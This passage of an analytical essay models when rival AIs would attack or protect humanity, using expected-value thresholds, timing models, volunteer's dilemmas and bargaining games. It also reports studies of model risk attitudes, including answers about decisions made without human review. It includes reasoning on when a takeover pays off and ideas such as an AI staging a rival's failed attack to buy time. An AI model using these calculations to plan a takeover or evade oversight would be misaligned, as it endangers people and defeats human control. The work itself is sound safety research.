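Rivals could also protect people by making an attack look too risky. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an agent unsure whether it is ahead will tend to prefer defence. In their example, an agent knows it is either six months ahead of its rival or six months behind, and thinks the two are equally likely. If it is behind and spends its time preparing an attack, its rival may strike while it is undefended.

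In a made-up example, an agent values defeating its rival at 100, surviving alongside it at 60 and being destroyed at 0. A leader's attack has a 50% chance of working against a follower that has prepared a defence, and always works against one that hasn't. A follower's attack never works. The agent expects its rival to attack if the rival is ahead.

| What the agent believes | Value of attacking | Value of defending |
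|---|---|---|
| It is certainly the leader | 80 | 60 |
| It has a 50% chance of being the leader | 40 | 45 |

An agent that knows it leads should attack, since it has a 50% chance of getting 100 and gets 60 otherwise, but one that doesn't know whether it leads should defend. With ten agents and no information about their order, each would give itself a 10% chance of leading and would face nine possible attackers.

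This caution could encourage attacks, though, because preparing one is safer when every other agent is only defending. In the example, an agent that expected its rival only to defend would value attacking at 70 and defending at 60, even without knowing who was ahead. Half the time it would be the leader and get an average of 80, and otherwise its attack would fail and leave it with 60. But if retaliation reduced the value of a failed attack to 20, attacking would be worth only 40.

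So the argument holds only if a failed attack leaves the attacker much worse off. In their two-agent model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise expect the leader to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They suggest that rivals could refuse to trade with a failed attacker or strike back at it. They also recommend keeping agents uncertain about each other's capabilities. Many political scientists would advise the opposite, because governments that know each other's strength can often agree on terms and avoid a war. The recommendation makes sense only if AIs cannot make such agreements, as the paper assumes.

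### More defenders and more attackers

Every new agent is also a possible attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. They would rather live with many AIs, about a tenth of which share those values, than depend entirely on one AI with a 10% chance of sharing them. This is reasonable if the friendly tenth can stop the others.

An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Each of n agents is hostile with probability h, and each hostile agent makes one attempt to kill everyone. Each agent that isn't hostile tries to stop every attempt, and has probability b of stopping any given one. If k agents are hostile, n − k are left to defend, and an attack gets past all of them with probability (1 − b)^(n−k). The total risk is the chance that at least one attack succeeds, averaged over the possible numbers of hostile agents:

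Risk = Σ C(n,k) × h^k × (1 − h)^(n−k) × {1 − [1 − (1 − b)^(n−k)]^k}

The sum runs from k = 1 to k = n, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. The table shows the results when h is 0.1.

| Number of agents | Risk if b = 0.5 | Risk if b = 0.2 | Risk if b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 20% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 15% | 48% |
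| 20 | 0.002% | 4% | 56% |

With ten agents, there is a 65% chance that at least one is hostile. If exactly one is hostile, its attack has to get past the other nine. The attack succeeds about once in 500 attempts if each defender has a 50% chance of stopping it, and 63% of the time if each has a 5% chance. Overall, ten agents are about twenty times safer than a single agent with the stronger defenders, and almost five times as dangerous with the weaker ones.

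The middle column, where each defender has a 20% chance of stopping an attack, is perhaps the most worrying. The risk doubles as the number of agents grows from one to five, and falls below its starting level only when there are many more. A world with a handful of leading AIs, which today's industry seems most likely to produce, could be more dangerous than a world with either one or twenty.

The formula also gives a rough check on the thought experiment with friendly AIs. Suppose that the other 90% are all hostile, which is harsher than anything the paper claims, and that each friendly AI has a 50% chance of stopping an attack. The risk is 90% with one agent, about 95% with ten and about 22% with a hundred. These numbers support the preference for a large population, but ten agents would be too few.

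All of these results assume that defenders succeed or fail independently, but defenders that used the same methods might all miss the same attack. If either every defender stops a given attack or none does, and nothing else changes, the risk in the ten-agent case with b at 0.5 rises from 0.5% to about 40%. The agents' goals could also be linked. If one training method makes all ten agents hostile or none of them, the risk returns to 10%, because no agent is left to stop an attack.

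The example also treats an attack that someone stops as harmless, although it might kill millions first, and assumes that hostile agents neither help nor fight one another. An obedient AI with no hostile goals of its own could still attack because its owner told it to, so h has to account for angry or deranged owners as well as badly trained AIs.

The number of agents may affect how many of them are hostile. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers AIs that care nothing for people but want what they produce. If people can move to a rival's territory, competition gives each AI a reason to take less from them, because driving them away would reduce its future income. This depends on people being able to leave and on the AI still wanting their output. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing worlds with one dominant AI and with many,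 describes an opposite effect of competition. An AI that spends part of its resources helping people may fall behind one that spends everything on its own growth, so the number of friendly AIs could shrink over time.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario with commentary. Its events are not evidence, but the commentary lists some advantages that each side would have when an AI attacks and others try to stop it. A hostile AI can choose whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against, and it can break laws without asking anyone, while a friendly AI that defers to people may have to wait for permission. But the friendly AI can tell the truth about itself, and if people believe it, they can give it more computing power than its opponents have. That support could matter a great deal in a slow conflict, but much less in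 an attack that was over in a week.

### Attacking now or waiting

The hostile agents in the formula attack whatever their chances, but a real one would probably consider whether an attack was worthwhile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this decision for a single AI that people might shut down. In one case, the AI earns one unit of reward per period, values each period's reward 1% less than the previous one's, and has a 1% chance of being shut down each period. Cooperating forever is worth about 50 units to it. Taking over removes the risk of shutdown and is worth about 99 units, minus any losses from the takeover itself.

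Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds and leaves formally modelling several AIs to future work, but we can roughly add rivals. Suppose an AI loses nothing if its takeover succeeds and is left with nothing if it fails. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 50.25 ÷ 99, or about 51%. An AI with a 90% chance would attack, but not if having to beat ten rivals lowered its chance to 35%.

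Those rivals might also destroy the AI if it waited. If they raised its risk of being shut down or destroyed from 1% to 5% per period, cooperating would be worth only about 17 units. Any chance of success above 17% would then justify an attack, so the AI with a 35% chance would now attack. Whether the ten rivals deter or provoke an attack therefore depends on both how much they lower its chance of success and how much they raise the risk of waiting.

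A pseudonymous blogger who doubts that AIs could take over quickly has built a simple model of when such an attack would come. An AI's chance of defeating humanity starts low and grows as it gathers knowledge and resources. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing other AIs that want the world for themselves. If each of N competitors is equally likely to win the final struggle, an AI's overall chance at time t is

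P(t) ÷ N(t),

where P(t) is its chance of defeating humanity. Waiting pays only while P grows faster than N.

The table shows two hypothetical cases. In both, the AI begins as the only competitor, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. In the first case, that chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of competitors grows by 50% a year. The second case swaps the growth rates.

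| Year | Overall chance, AI improves faster | Overall chance, competitors multiply faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the first case, the AI should wait about six years and eight months, until it is sure of defeating humanity. Its overall chance peaks then at almost 7% and falls afterward because competitors keep arriving. In the second case, the AI's chance is highest on the first day, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly lose. This would be true even if its initial chance were one in a million.

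An AI might also choose a quicker plan that was less likely to work. Suppose that, in the first case, another plan triples the AI's chance of defeating humanity every year, up to a limit of 50%. The chance reaches that limit after about three and a half years, when there are only about four competitors, so the AI's overall chance of success is about 12%, compared with 7% if it waited for certainty. Rivals have cut humanity's chance of losing to this attack from 100% to 50%, but they have brought the attack forward by three years.

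The number of competitors could grow quickly even if only a few companies build AI. The blogger also counts updated versions of the same AI as competitors, so a company that released a new model every few months could create several a year.

The blogger's model depends heavily on its assumption that every AI wants total victory, and it doesn't let AIs settle for a deal. In the first case, an AI's best chance of winning with the slower plan was about 7%, so an AI that could share the world would rather not attack if sharing gave it more than about 7% of the value of ruling alone. Many goals would probably meet that condition. In the scenario from AI Futures Project, two hostile AIs put their chance of a takeover at 10% and know they will lose their advantage if they wait. They try to provoke a war between countries, and when that fails they settle for a deal.

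The model also assumes that an AI knows its chances. In practice, P and N would be guesses about events that had never happened. If ten AIs each made an independent guess, the first to attack would probably be one that had overestimated its chances, which would make failed attacks more common. But an AI could also underestimate its chances and wait for years after becoming able to win.

Finally, the model matters only if gaining the power to defeat humanity takes a long time. The blogger accepts that if the first capable AI could gain that power within months, later AIs would arrive too late to affect its decision.

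### Failed attacks as warnings

The blogger expects a long series of failed attacks if competitors multiply faster than AIs improve. Some AIs would attack their developers with little hope of success, others would try to escape or sabotage their replacements, and many would inform on each other. On this view, a slow takeover would be very hard to miss.

A series of failed attacks is reassuring only if people learn from it. If a hundred independent attacks each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each failure led to better security that reduced the next attack's chance by a tenth, the total risk would be about 10%, however many attacks followed. If each failure halved the next attack's chance, the total risk would stay below 2%.

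One advantage of a world with many AIs is that people may be able to learn from their mistakes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that almost nobody solves a hard problem without trial and error. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to make GPT-4 behave well without seeing it or anything like it, but a few years of experience with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. If no single AI can take over, people have time to learn from mistakes with the first one and do better with the second, as long as the early failures are small enough to survive.

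How much people would learn is harder to predict. In the scenario from AI Futures Project, an AI's software update kills four hospital patients, and the resulting protests lead to closer government supervision. One reader found this implausible, thinking that people would forget four deaths within days, that changing policy might take about 10,000 deaths, and that the new policy would probably be bad.

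People could also draw the wrong lesson from failed attacks. In the blogger's model, AIs that improve slowly attack immediately, while faster ones wait. Defences that stopped a dozen weak AIs might do little against a strong one, and a run of easy victories could make people overconfident. The blogger also suggests that an AI might deliberately help a competitor carry out a limited attack that would fail, so that frightened governments would slow the release of new AIs and give the AI that helped more time to prepare.

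### Rivals uniting against the leader

An attacker strong enough to defeat each rival separately might still lose to several at once. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares this to strategy games such as Civilization, in which a large empire grows faster than a small one. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually stays ahead. But human opponents ally against the leader, and the game often settles into a contest between two balanced blocs.

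Suppose the leader has a strength of 40, each of four rivals has 15, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can defeat any two rivals together, but any three can defeat the leader. Each rival would prefer the other three to do the fighting, and if two stay out, the leader wins. The alliance also has to form quickly. If the leader doubled its strength every month while its rivals' strength stayed the same, it would be stronger than all four combined after about 18 days.

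According to a footnote in the essay, alliances of this kind form more easily in games than they have in history. Players can talk to each other instantly, and most care only about winning, while real empires communicated slowly and had other priorities. Superintelligent agents might be more like players than empires in both respects. However, a player can see the whole map, whereas an AI preparing an attack would hide its strength for as long as it could.

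The blogger predicts similar alliances if killing humanity would also give the attacker a decisive advantage over other AIs. Whenever one AI came close to success, all the others would urgently need to stop it, including those that planned to attack humanity themselves. They might even help people defeat it, and then do the same to the next AI that got ahead. But they would still attack people who threatened all of them at once, for example by trying to shut down the electricity grid.

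*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), makes the same argument about extinction. An AI that didn't care about people might still prevent human extinction if it thought its opponents would gain more from it than it would. Wu adds that building a counter to a new weapon usually takes less time than using the weapon to dominate everyone. This comparison is less helpful for an attack on people, since an attacker can kill them without dominating its rivals, and protecting them may take much longer than preparing the attack. Wu also considers only worlds in which no AI can destroy or control another, which leaves out the most dangerous case for humans, where one AI is about to gain that power.

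Rivals that unite only to stop a leader would have no reason to save people from an attack that left the balance of power unchanged. Suppose four equally strong AIs each control their own factories and no longer need human workers. If one of them released a disease that killed every human but took nothing from the other three, the balance of power would stay the same. Whether the others tried to stop it would depend on whether any of them wanted humans to survive.

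## Which goals lead an agent to attack humans or to protect them

Even if one agent could kill everyone and a rival could stop it, either might have no reason to act. What each does depends on what it wants, what it already has and what it expects to lose.

### When an attack is worth making

Let W be the value an agent places on attacking and winning, N the value of not attacking, and F the value of attacking and failing. If the agent thinks its chance of winning is p, an attack is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. Attacking is better than not attacking if

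pW + (1 − p)F > N,

which is the same as

p > (N − F) ÷ (W − F).

An agent that values winning at 100, not attacking at 10 and failing at 0 should attack if its chance of winning is above 10%. An agent that values the same outcomes at 10, 9 and 0 should attack only if its chance is above 90%. Two agents with identical weapons and a 50% chance of winning could therefore make opposite choices.

What an agent would lose by failing matters as much as what it would gain by winning. If failing would leave the first agent with 9 instead of 0, the chance of success it needs to justify an attack drops from 10% to about 1%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an agent that would be no worse off after a failed attack should attack if it has any chance of success.

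N is the value of the best alternative, which may be a different kind of attack. Suppose a plan to kill everyone has a 60% chance of success, and a plan to take control but leave people alive has a 55% chance. If the agent values the two successes at 100 and 98, and failure at 0, the killing plan is worth 60 and the takeover about 54. But if a mild dislike of killing lowers the value of the first success to 85, the killing plan is worth 51, and the agent chooses the takeover. Carlsmith calls this kind of reluctance "inhibition". An agent could have enough of it to rule out mass killing but not enough to rule out a takeover.

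The formula uses the agent's own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI attempting a takeover sees a realistic chance of success and judges its chances fairly well. An overconfident AI might attack when its true chance of success was far below its threshold.

### Open-ended and satiable goals

The agent with values of 100, 10 and 0 has an open-ended goal, meaning one it can always achieve much more fully with more resources. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI has such a goal, since a tenth of the world's computers would give it about a tenth of the value it could get from all of them. The agent with values of 10, 9 and 0 has a satiable goal, which a modest amount of resources nearly fulfils. For example, it might want to keep one museum in good repair.

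Philosophers disagree about how many goals are open-ended in practice. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the objection that extreme power generally serves a goal no better than moderate power does. A very capable AI might also find a more direct way to achieve its goal than gathering power, just as specialists often do better than generalists. The paper replies that extreme resources would probably still be useful to an AI, partly because it need not be confined to one body and could use them to process more information and change more of the world.

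Many agents could have both goals that need few resources and goals that need control of everything. Suppose an AI gets 99% of what it wants from a small, secure supply of computers and could get the last 1% only by controlling everything. If it would lose everything by failing, it would need at least a 99% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. Similarly, if Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips is already 99.9% sure of its count, taking over the world could add at most 0.1%, so it would need at least a 99.9% chance of success.

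These thresholds protect people only from an agent that might lose. An agent that is certain to win should attack for even the smallest gain, unless it dislikes something about the attack itself. Satiable goals therefore protect people much better in a world with comparable rivals, where no agent can be sure of winning.

Developers might be able to raise an AI's threshold for attacking by giving it some of what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns the AI against its developers. Suppose an AI has a satiable goal worth 10 to it. If it has nothing, it loses nothing by attacking and failing. If its developers give it 9, and would take that away after a failed attack, its threshold rises from zero to a 90% chance of success. The essay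 recommends this only if it doesn't make the AI much less useful or create a substantial risk of more ambitious goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly suggest building AIs whose satisfaction has an upper limit, so that they gain less from defeating every rival.

### Long and short horizons

An attack usually has immediate drawbacks and later benefits, so it appeals most to an agent that cares about the distant future. Saklakov finds that short-sighted AIs do not confront humans even when facing a considerable risk of shutdown, because they value the future too little to give up reward now.

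Suppose an AI earns one unit of reward per period and has a 20% chance of being shut down after each one. To attempt a takeover, it must give up this period's reward, but success would remove the risk of shutdown. If it values each period 1% less than the one before, a successful takeover is worth 99 units and cooperating is worth less than 5. If failure leaves it with nothing, it does better by attacking whenever its chance of success is above about 5%. But if it values each period half as much as the one before, a successful takeover is worth 1 unit and cooperating is worth about 1.7, so it does better by cooperating even if a takeover is certain to succeed.

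A short-sighted AI could still be dangerous if an attack benefited it immediately. It would also be a poor protector. If human extinction would harm it only in ten years, when its machines wore out, it would have little reason to give up anything today to protect humans.

### Attitudes to risk

Agents also differ in how they value gambles. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average amount of resources it expects to get. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To make it cooperate, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it might not believe such an offer.

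Forethought would rather train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, the AI values w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value never exceeds 1, however large w becomes, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the AI than $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. The AI will prefer a promised payment of x dollars to rebelling if 0.51 × u(x) is above 0.5, which requires about $394. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would require about $3.94 million, still tiny compared with half the universe.

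The table extends the main example to other chances.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Smallest payment that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

The last row is a serious problem for a plan to restrain superintelligence. Forethought accepts that payments would not work on an AI that was more confident of winning than of being paid. It hopes that earlier, less confident AIs would accept payment to reveal any hidden goals and help make later systems safe. Comparable rivals could also help by making an AI less confident of winning.

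An agent that is cautious about resources can still be dangerous to humans. Forethought describes an AI that cares only about human welfare but is very risk-averse about it. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a far worse future. It therefore warns developers not to combine strong risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

### The goals behind Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's ranking

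Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that a leader will usually attack, but this depends on how the agents rank the possible outcomes. Attacking and winning is by far the best outcome. The second best is pursuing other goals without being attacked. Defending successfully and attacking but failing are only slightly worse than that, and both leave the agent with a lasting enemy. Being destroyed is by far the worst, whether the agent's defence failed, it had no defence, or its rival struck while the agent was preparing its own attack.

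The table gives invented values that fit this ranking for an agent with an open-ended goal, and shows how they might change for one with a satiable goal.

| Outcome | Open-ended goal | Satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and wins | 100 | 10 |
| Is left in peace | 10 | 9 |
| Defends successfully | 9 | 8 |
| Attacks, fails and survives | 9 | 8 |
| Is destroyed | 0 | 0 |

If a failed attack leaves the attacker alive, the agent with the open-ended goal should attack when its chance of victory is at least 1%, while the one with the satiable goal needs a 50% chance. If failure means destruction, the thresholds rise to 10% for the open-ended goal and 90% for the satiable one.

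Victory is worth much more to an agent than peace only if the agent has an open-ended goal and a horizon long enough to include the benefits of ruling, which come later. The agent must also want something different from its rival, because it loses little by sharing the world with a rival that has the same goal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume much of this from the start, because they consider only AIs that seek power.

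Their ranking covers rivals but not what happens to humans. An AI that valued people above everything else might rather be destroyed by another friendly AI than win a war that killed everyone.

### Why a rival might want humans to survive

There are four main reasons why human extinction might harm an agent. They differ in how long they last and whom they protect.

| Reason to prevent an attack | Once the agent can manage without people | What the reason protects |
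|---|---|---|
| It values people | Remains | People, though perhaps not everyone |
| It needs their labour | Disappears | Useful workers and those who support them |
| The attack would damage what it owns | Remains for machines, but mostly disappears for money and contracts | The agent's property |
| The attack is a step towards defeating it | Remains while the rivalry lasts | The agent's position |

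An agent's most durable reason to protect humans is that it values them. Saklakov finds that an AI whose goals match those of humans would lose by confronting them, however powerful it was, but a mostly aligned AI might still have a small incentive to do so. An agent can also value people in ways that protect only a few. One that only wants the species to survive might be content with 5,000 people in a refuge, and one trained to serve a single company or government might protect only that group. An agent that cares about the welfare of everyone alive would have a reason to prevent even an attack that left enough survivors for humanity to recover.

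Even a selfish agent could protect a large workforce because it needed human labour, a need AI Impacts emphasised. This might be its strongest reason to protect people in the early years, but once robots could replace those workers, the same agent might be indifferent to an attack on humanity.

Owning property gives an agent a reason to protect people only if an attack on them would also threaten that property. A nuclear war would destroy data centres and power lines as well as cities, so an AI that owned any of these would want to prevent it. A disease that killed only humans would leave the machines intact, but it would still ruin an agent whose wealth consisted of money, customers and contracts, because these depend on living people. A self-sufficient agent, however, would have little use for that kind of wealth.

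Rivalry gives an agent a reason to protect humans from another agent only if killing them would strengthen the attacker. The attacker might, for instance, gain the land, factories and power stations that people had been using, or eliminate armies that fought on its rival's side. The rival could prevent this by defending the people, but seizing half of the factories itself might work just as well. Humans would benefit most if protecting them was also the easiest way for the rival to protect its own position.

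An agent may have several of these reasons at once, and they can change at different times. Suppose it values people at 5 and their labour at 50, and helping them means giving up something it values at 10. It should help while it needs workers but not once it has replaced them, even though it cares about people as much as before.

### Why protectors might leave it to each other

An agent with a stake in human survival may still do nothing to protect it. Suppose the agent would lose 10 units of utility if humans went extinct, and trying to prevent extinction would use up 1 unit. It should act only if doing so raises humanity's chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. In an earlier example, each defender had only a 5% chance of stopping an attack, so an agent in that position should stay out.

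An agent might also not intervene because it expects another agent to do so. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n agents would each lose L if humanity died out, and any one of them could prevent it by giving up c. Each would rather act than let everyone die, but would prefer that another agent did it instead.

If the agents are alike and cannot communicate, the natural solution is for each to act with some probability. Call the chance that a given agent stays out q. An agent that acts loses c. One that stays out loses L only if the other n − 1 agents all stay out too, so its expected loss is L × q^(n−1). An agent will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost it the same, so

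c = L × q^(n−1),

and therefore

q = (c ÷ L)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c ÷ L)^(n/(n−1)). The table gives the results if acting costs a tenth of the loss.

| Number of protectors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

A single protector always acts, because it has nobody else to rely on. The chance that nobody acts is 1% with two protectors and about 8% with ten. Adding more protectors makes people slightly less safe, although the risk never rises above 10%. If a protector would lose half as much by acting as it would if nobody acted, the chances rise to 25% with two protectors and about 46% with ten.

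Agents that can coordinate can escape the dilemma by choosing one protector in advance, taking turns or sharing the burden. If ten agents split the burden equally, each would bear only a hundredth of what it would otherwise lose. They could also follow a simple rule, such as having the closest agent respond to each attack. Superintelligent agents might agree on such a rule very quickly, provided they trusted each other to follow it and noticed the attack in time.

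The dilemma is also less serious if the protectors share a goal. If ten AIs want only for humans to flourish, none would hold back from protecting them to save its own resources, though the group might still fail through confusion. Selfish protectors, such as agents that each need human workers, would have more reason to wait for another to act.

In reality, defenders may be more or less likely to act than in this example. If one defender could easily fail, each would have less reason to assume that the others had solved the problem. But an attacker might threaten to retaliate against whichever agent acted first, which would make volunteering riskier.

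### If a tenth of AIs share human values

If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent AIs shares those values. With 50 AIs, the chance is more than 99%. Such an AI would be an ally to humans, but it could help only if it were strong enough and chose to act.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might have some influence even if most of the AIs did not share human values. Small countries often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same among competing AIs. But a small country usually has something a larger ally wants, such as a vote, a port or soldiers. Humans might have nothing to offer once machines could do everything better, which would weaken the comparison.

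The tenth of the AIs that help people may also have much less than a tenth of the power, since helping could slow their growth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that long wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders. They add that variety among AIs makes it harder for one attack to defeat them all, but may also prevent developers from using the same method to make them all safe.

Carlsmith doubts that having many AIs is much better than having one if none of them shares human values. He imagines the AIs dividing the universe and each filling its share with something different, such as paperclips, staples or thumbtacks. For a human, this would be no better than a universe of paperclips alone. He notes that many people feel a balance of power would help, perhaps because rivals would stop each other from pursuing their goals to extremes. He has not found a strong argument for this view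 but would like to see one.

His doubt is mainly about how good the distant future would be, so it doesn't show that rivals would fail to stop an attack next year. AIs that cared nothing for people might keep them alive for decades because they needed workers or feared each other. But if those reasons disappeared, AIs that wanted only to make paperclips, staples or thumbtacks would have no reason to leave anything for humans, even if there were a balance of power among them.

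Carlsmith sees more hope in an agent that gives some weight to what others want, even if its own values are different. An AI that mostly wanted staples but gave a little weight to human wishes could leave people the Earth and still have almost everything else. Humans could also make themselves safer by taking the same attitude toward AIs. If they credibly promised to share power and resources with AIs, those AIs would have more to lose by attacking.

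### What current models show

No one can yet look inside an AI and find the values this formula needs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent the goals of today's AIs are, if they have coherent goals at all. Researchers can, however, offer AI models choices and look for patterns in the answers.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to choose between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, varying the certain amount to find the point at which each model switched. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in most situations, generally choosing the option with the higher average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially about its own autonomy and influence.

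One question was how many decisions out of every 100 an AI should be allowed to make without human review. The models chose between a guaranteed number and a gamble with an equal chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 on the grounds that 45 was higher. They may have treated the question as arithmetic, or they may have wanted as much freedom from human control as possible, which would be alarming. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice.

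The models also became more cautious as the amounts grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average. For one worth $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% below the average, and Claude Sonnet 5, the most cautious of the four leading models in this test, would accept one 24% below. The less risk-averse AI in Forethought's example, which would want $3.94 million to cooperate, would accept about 43% less than the average. If the models' answers reflected how they would really behave, even Claude Sonnet 5 would be less risk-averse at that scale than an AI that Forethought thinks humans could afford to pay.

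Developers may be able to make AIs more risk-averse. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to be risk-averse about small sums, then tested it on astronomically large ones. They report that it chose the safe option 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% afterwards, depending on the method. Even with the best method, it chose another option about a third of the time.

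In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave as though they always had in front of them a short list of first-person statements describing a risk-averse character. The training worked much better on two of Google's Gemma models than on two Qwen models. All four also became more likely to prefer short-term rewards. That might make an AI less likely to attempt a long, demanding takeover, but it could also make it less likely to protect people from a distant threat.

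All three studies rely mostly on hypothetical choices. In the training experiments, the "cooperate" option offers a good chance of a moderate prize, so a model that chooses it hasn't turned down a real opportunity to seize power. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, whereas a real attack might have a small chance of an enormous gain. They also did not try to separate a model's dislike of risk from how much use it has for more money or computing power, and they don't know whether the answers predict what models will do when they act on their own.

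Learning about a superintelligent agent this way would be even harder. Forethought notes that an AI that wanted vast resources and understood it was in training might give cautious answers so that its developers would release it. Researchers can check whether caution about $1,000 carries over to $100,000, but they cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it declines.

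## Whether rival agents would keep the peace, and whether humans would share in it

Agents with different goals could divide the world by agreement instead of fighting, as countries divide territory by treaty. If the agreement gave humans a secure place, it might protect them for as long as it lasted. But the agents might also make a peace that left humans out, or fail to make one and start a war in which humans died as bystanders.

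### Why equals might prefer a bargain

Suppose n equally strong agents each want as many resources as possible, and a war between them would leave one winner with everything. Each has a 1/n chance of winning, so to a risk-neutral agent fighting is worth the same as a certain share of 1/n. But war also destroys things. If it destroys a fraction c of all resources, fighting is worth only

(1 − c) ÷ n,

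which is less than 1/n whenever c is above zero. With ten agents and a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, each would get 8% on average by fighting and 10% by sharing equally.

Risk-averse agents should be even more willing to share. An agent that values resources by their square root would prefer any guaranteed share above 1% to a 10% chance of everything. An agent that cares mostly about having everything should be less willing. If it values resources by their square, it would reject a guaranteed 10% and fight for a 10% chance of everything, unless the war would destroy more than about two-thirds of the resources.

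The agents don't have to be equally strong for this to work. Suppose one of two risk-neutral agents has a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting is worth 48% of the original total to the stronger agent and 32% to the weaker one. Both therefore do better under any agreement that gives the stronger agent between 48% and 68%.

### Why bargains fail

Countries have often fought wars that left both sides worse off than a deal would have. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw on the political scientist James Fearon to explain how two countries can both go to war expecting to win. They think AI would make this mistake easier because countries can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and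 a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computers.

The table applies this to two risk-neutral agents that equally overestimate their chances of winning. It shows how much a war would have to destroy for there to still be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

| Chance of victory that each agent expects | Share of resources war must destroy |
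|---|---|
| 50% | Any amount |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

The agents could try to correct the mistake by showing each other what they can do. But an agent that reveals a secret weapon helps its rival prepare for it, and a weak agent has good reason to bluff. Rendall and colleagues also see ways very capable AI could help keep the peace, for instance by monitoring agreements and making fewer errors of judgement than human leaders.

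Bargains can also fail because nobody can enforce a promise about the future. Suppose two agents are equally strong today, but next year one of them will have only a 20% chance of winning, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything. Fighting now would get the declining agent 45% of everything on average. The rising agent may promise its rival half, but next year the rising agent could expect 72% from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 28%. The declining agent knows this, so it attacks today. If we ignore what the declining agent earns in the meantime, peace is possible only if the war would destroy at least 23% of everything.

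Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call this problem the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. The problem could be severe among AIs because an agent that improves itself might overtake its rivals within months.

The other main obstacle is an advantage to striking first. In an example from the blogger who modelled when AIs would attack, two AIs, A and B, both plan to defeat humanity. Each can attack the other now or wait while they both grow stronger. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

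| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Attacking gets A 51 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 10 if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 20 each instead of 50.

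Betraying a peaceful partner gains A only one point here, 51 instead of 50, so a small penalty would remove the temptation. But fear could still cause a war. If a penalty cut the payoff for betrayal to 49, waiting would earn A one point more than attacking if B also waited, but 10 points less if B attacked. A should therefore wait only if it was at least 91% sure that B would wait too.

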